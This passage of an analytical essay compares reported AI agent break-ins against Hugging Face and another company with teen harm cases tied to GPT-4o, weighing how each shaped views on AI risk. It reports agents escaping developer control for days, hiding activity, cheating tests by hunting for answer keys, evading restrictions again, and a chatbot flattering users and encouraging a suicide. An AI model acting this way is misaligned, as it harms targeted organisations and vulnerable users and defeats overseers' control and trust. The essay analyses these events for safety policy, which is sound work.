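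Anthropic came closer to claiming that it had the problem under control. It expressed "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and controls, and more alignment work, could overcome this type of risk, partly because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. Anthropic acknowledged that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

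### Warning shot or faulty test

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face, which involved its own product, a "warning shot" for the company and the world. But it said the attack was evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", and OpenAI can offer to build those safeguards. It also said that defenders would have to prepare for faster attackers that use AI. A company can therefore call an attack a warning shot and still conclude that the remedy is better engineering.

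The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, drew a broader conclusion in *AISN #78*. It argued that the attack demonstrated the same risks the employees' letter describes, those of capable systems that are hard to control and misaligned with human interests.

Anthropic described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model during a test. That description is reasonable for a model that believed it was in a simulation, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four runs of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

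Some people made similar excuses for OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis of the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Others blamed the test. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, David Spies points out that ExploitGym's tasks can have several solutions, that only one counts, and that the model isn't told which one. A model trying to score well then has a reason to look for the answer key.

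But a badly designed test doesn't make the behaviour harmless. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then rewarded it. If training tasks have the same flaw as ExploitGym, a model can learn that cheating succeeds where honest work fails. The test is at fault, but training has still produced something the developer did not want.

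Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said many people he knew were claiming the attack showed that current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied those techniques to some of the models involved, in which case the attack couldn't show that the techniques fail. He worried that people concerned about AI would overclaim and "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Soares and Miller run the same risk when they use Raine's death to make a claim about every company's ability to control its models.

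The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little damage the attack did. Astral Codex Ten replies that a first symptom of cancer may be only a mild cough, meaning that a danger that first appears in a mild form can still grow or have many more chances to do harm. But this reply works only if we already have good reason to expect something worse. Doctors know how cancer develops because they have seen many patients, but nobody has seen how a more capable AI would behave.

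Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, took a middle position, saying that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

### Compared with the teen cases

The teen cases have victims anyone can grieve for, whereas the break-ins hurt organisations. The best-known victim, Hugging Face, is an AI company with its own commercial interests. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for transparency and $100 million to help its users build defences. He also publicised the company's use of a freely downloadable Chinese model to analyse the attack, which suits a business built on sharing such models. Bereaved parents are likely to move more voters than Hugging Face, but the break-ins seem to have had more effect than the teen cases on people who build AI. Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

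The break-ins are easier than the Raine case to connect to a loss of human control, because the agents escaped their developer's control for several days. The agents also hid some of their activity, which GPT-4o did not do in the teen cases. The break-ins still fell well short of what strategists feared. The agents were trying to pass a test, some refused to take part on ethical grounds, and Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere.

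The break-ins are more closely connected to catastrophic risk than the teen harms are, so fixing them would weaken advocates' case more. An advocate can fairly dismiss parental controls as beside the point. But if OpenAI had stopped its agents from breaking out, and outside testers had confirmed it, that would have been real evidence of control. People would have been right to find it more reassuring than a fix for the teen harms.

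In both cases people blamed the company more than the technology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, and OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed some of the behaviour in late May. But Delangue said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", while the Raines accuse it of putting engagement ahead of their son's safety.

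Fiora Starlight, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, lists GPT-4o and the attack on Hugging Face together as alignment "warning shots". She blames both on OpenAI training its models too hard towards a narrow goal, which was engagement for GPT-4o and technical ability for the agents. Her view supports Soares's claim that the two have a common cause. But she also thinks Anthropic does better, so her remedy is for OpenAI to train its models differently, a much smaller step than a worldwide ban.

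A narrow remedy was again much easier than a broad one. OpenAI could isolate its tests and monitor its agents within weeks, but the employees wrote in their letter that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development. Soares thought the letter was far too weak. In his critique, which thezvi quotes, he objects that its mention of "security measures" makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. He also compares future machines that ignore instructions with ChatGPT, which in his account kept flattering users after OpenAI told it to stop and then encouraged a teenager's suicide.

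The remedies for the break-ins are narrow, but they at least concern the most powerful models. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers who would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced those motives. A government that later wanted to regulate catastrophic risk could learn much more from those records than from a list of linked parent accounts.

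The break-ins may have led companies and politicians to take catastrophic risk more seriously because they were closer to what strategists had described, but one comparison can't prove it. The two cases differ in who was hurt, what the event seemed to reveal, what people accused the company of and what the narrow remedies covered. Even if each of these had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and we have seen two. Other things also changed between the cases, since Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and in June had called for a way to pause, and legislators had spent a year hearing about chatbots and children.

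The comparison is weakest on backfire. OpenAI's repairs lasted less than a month before another agent got past its restrictions, so people never had to decide what to think about an agent problem that a company had fixed.
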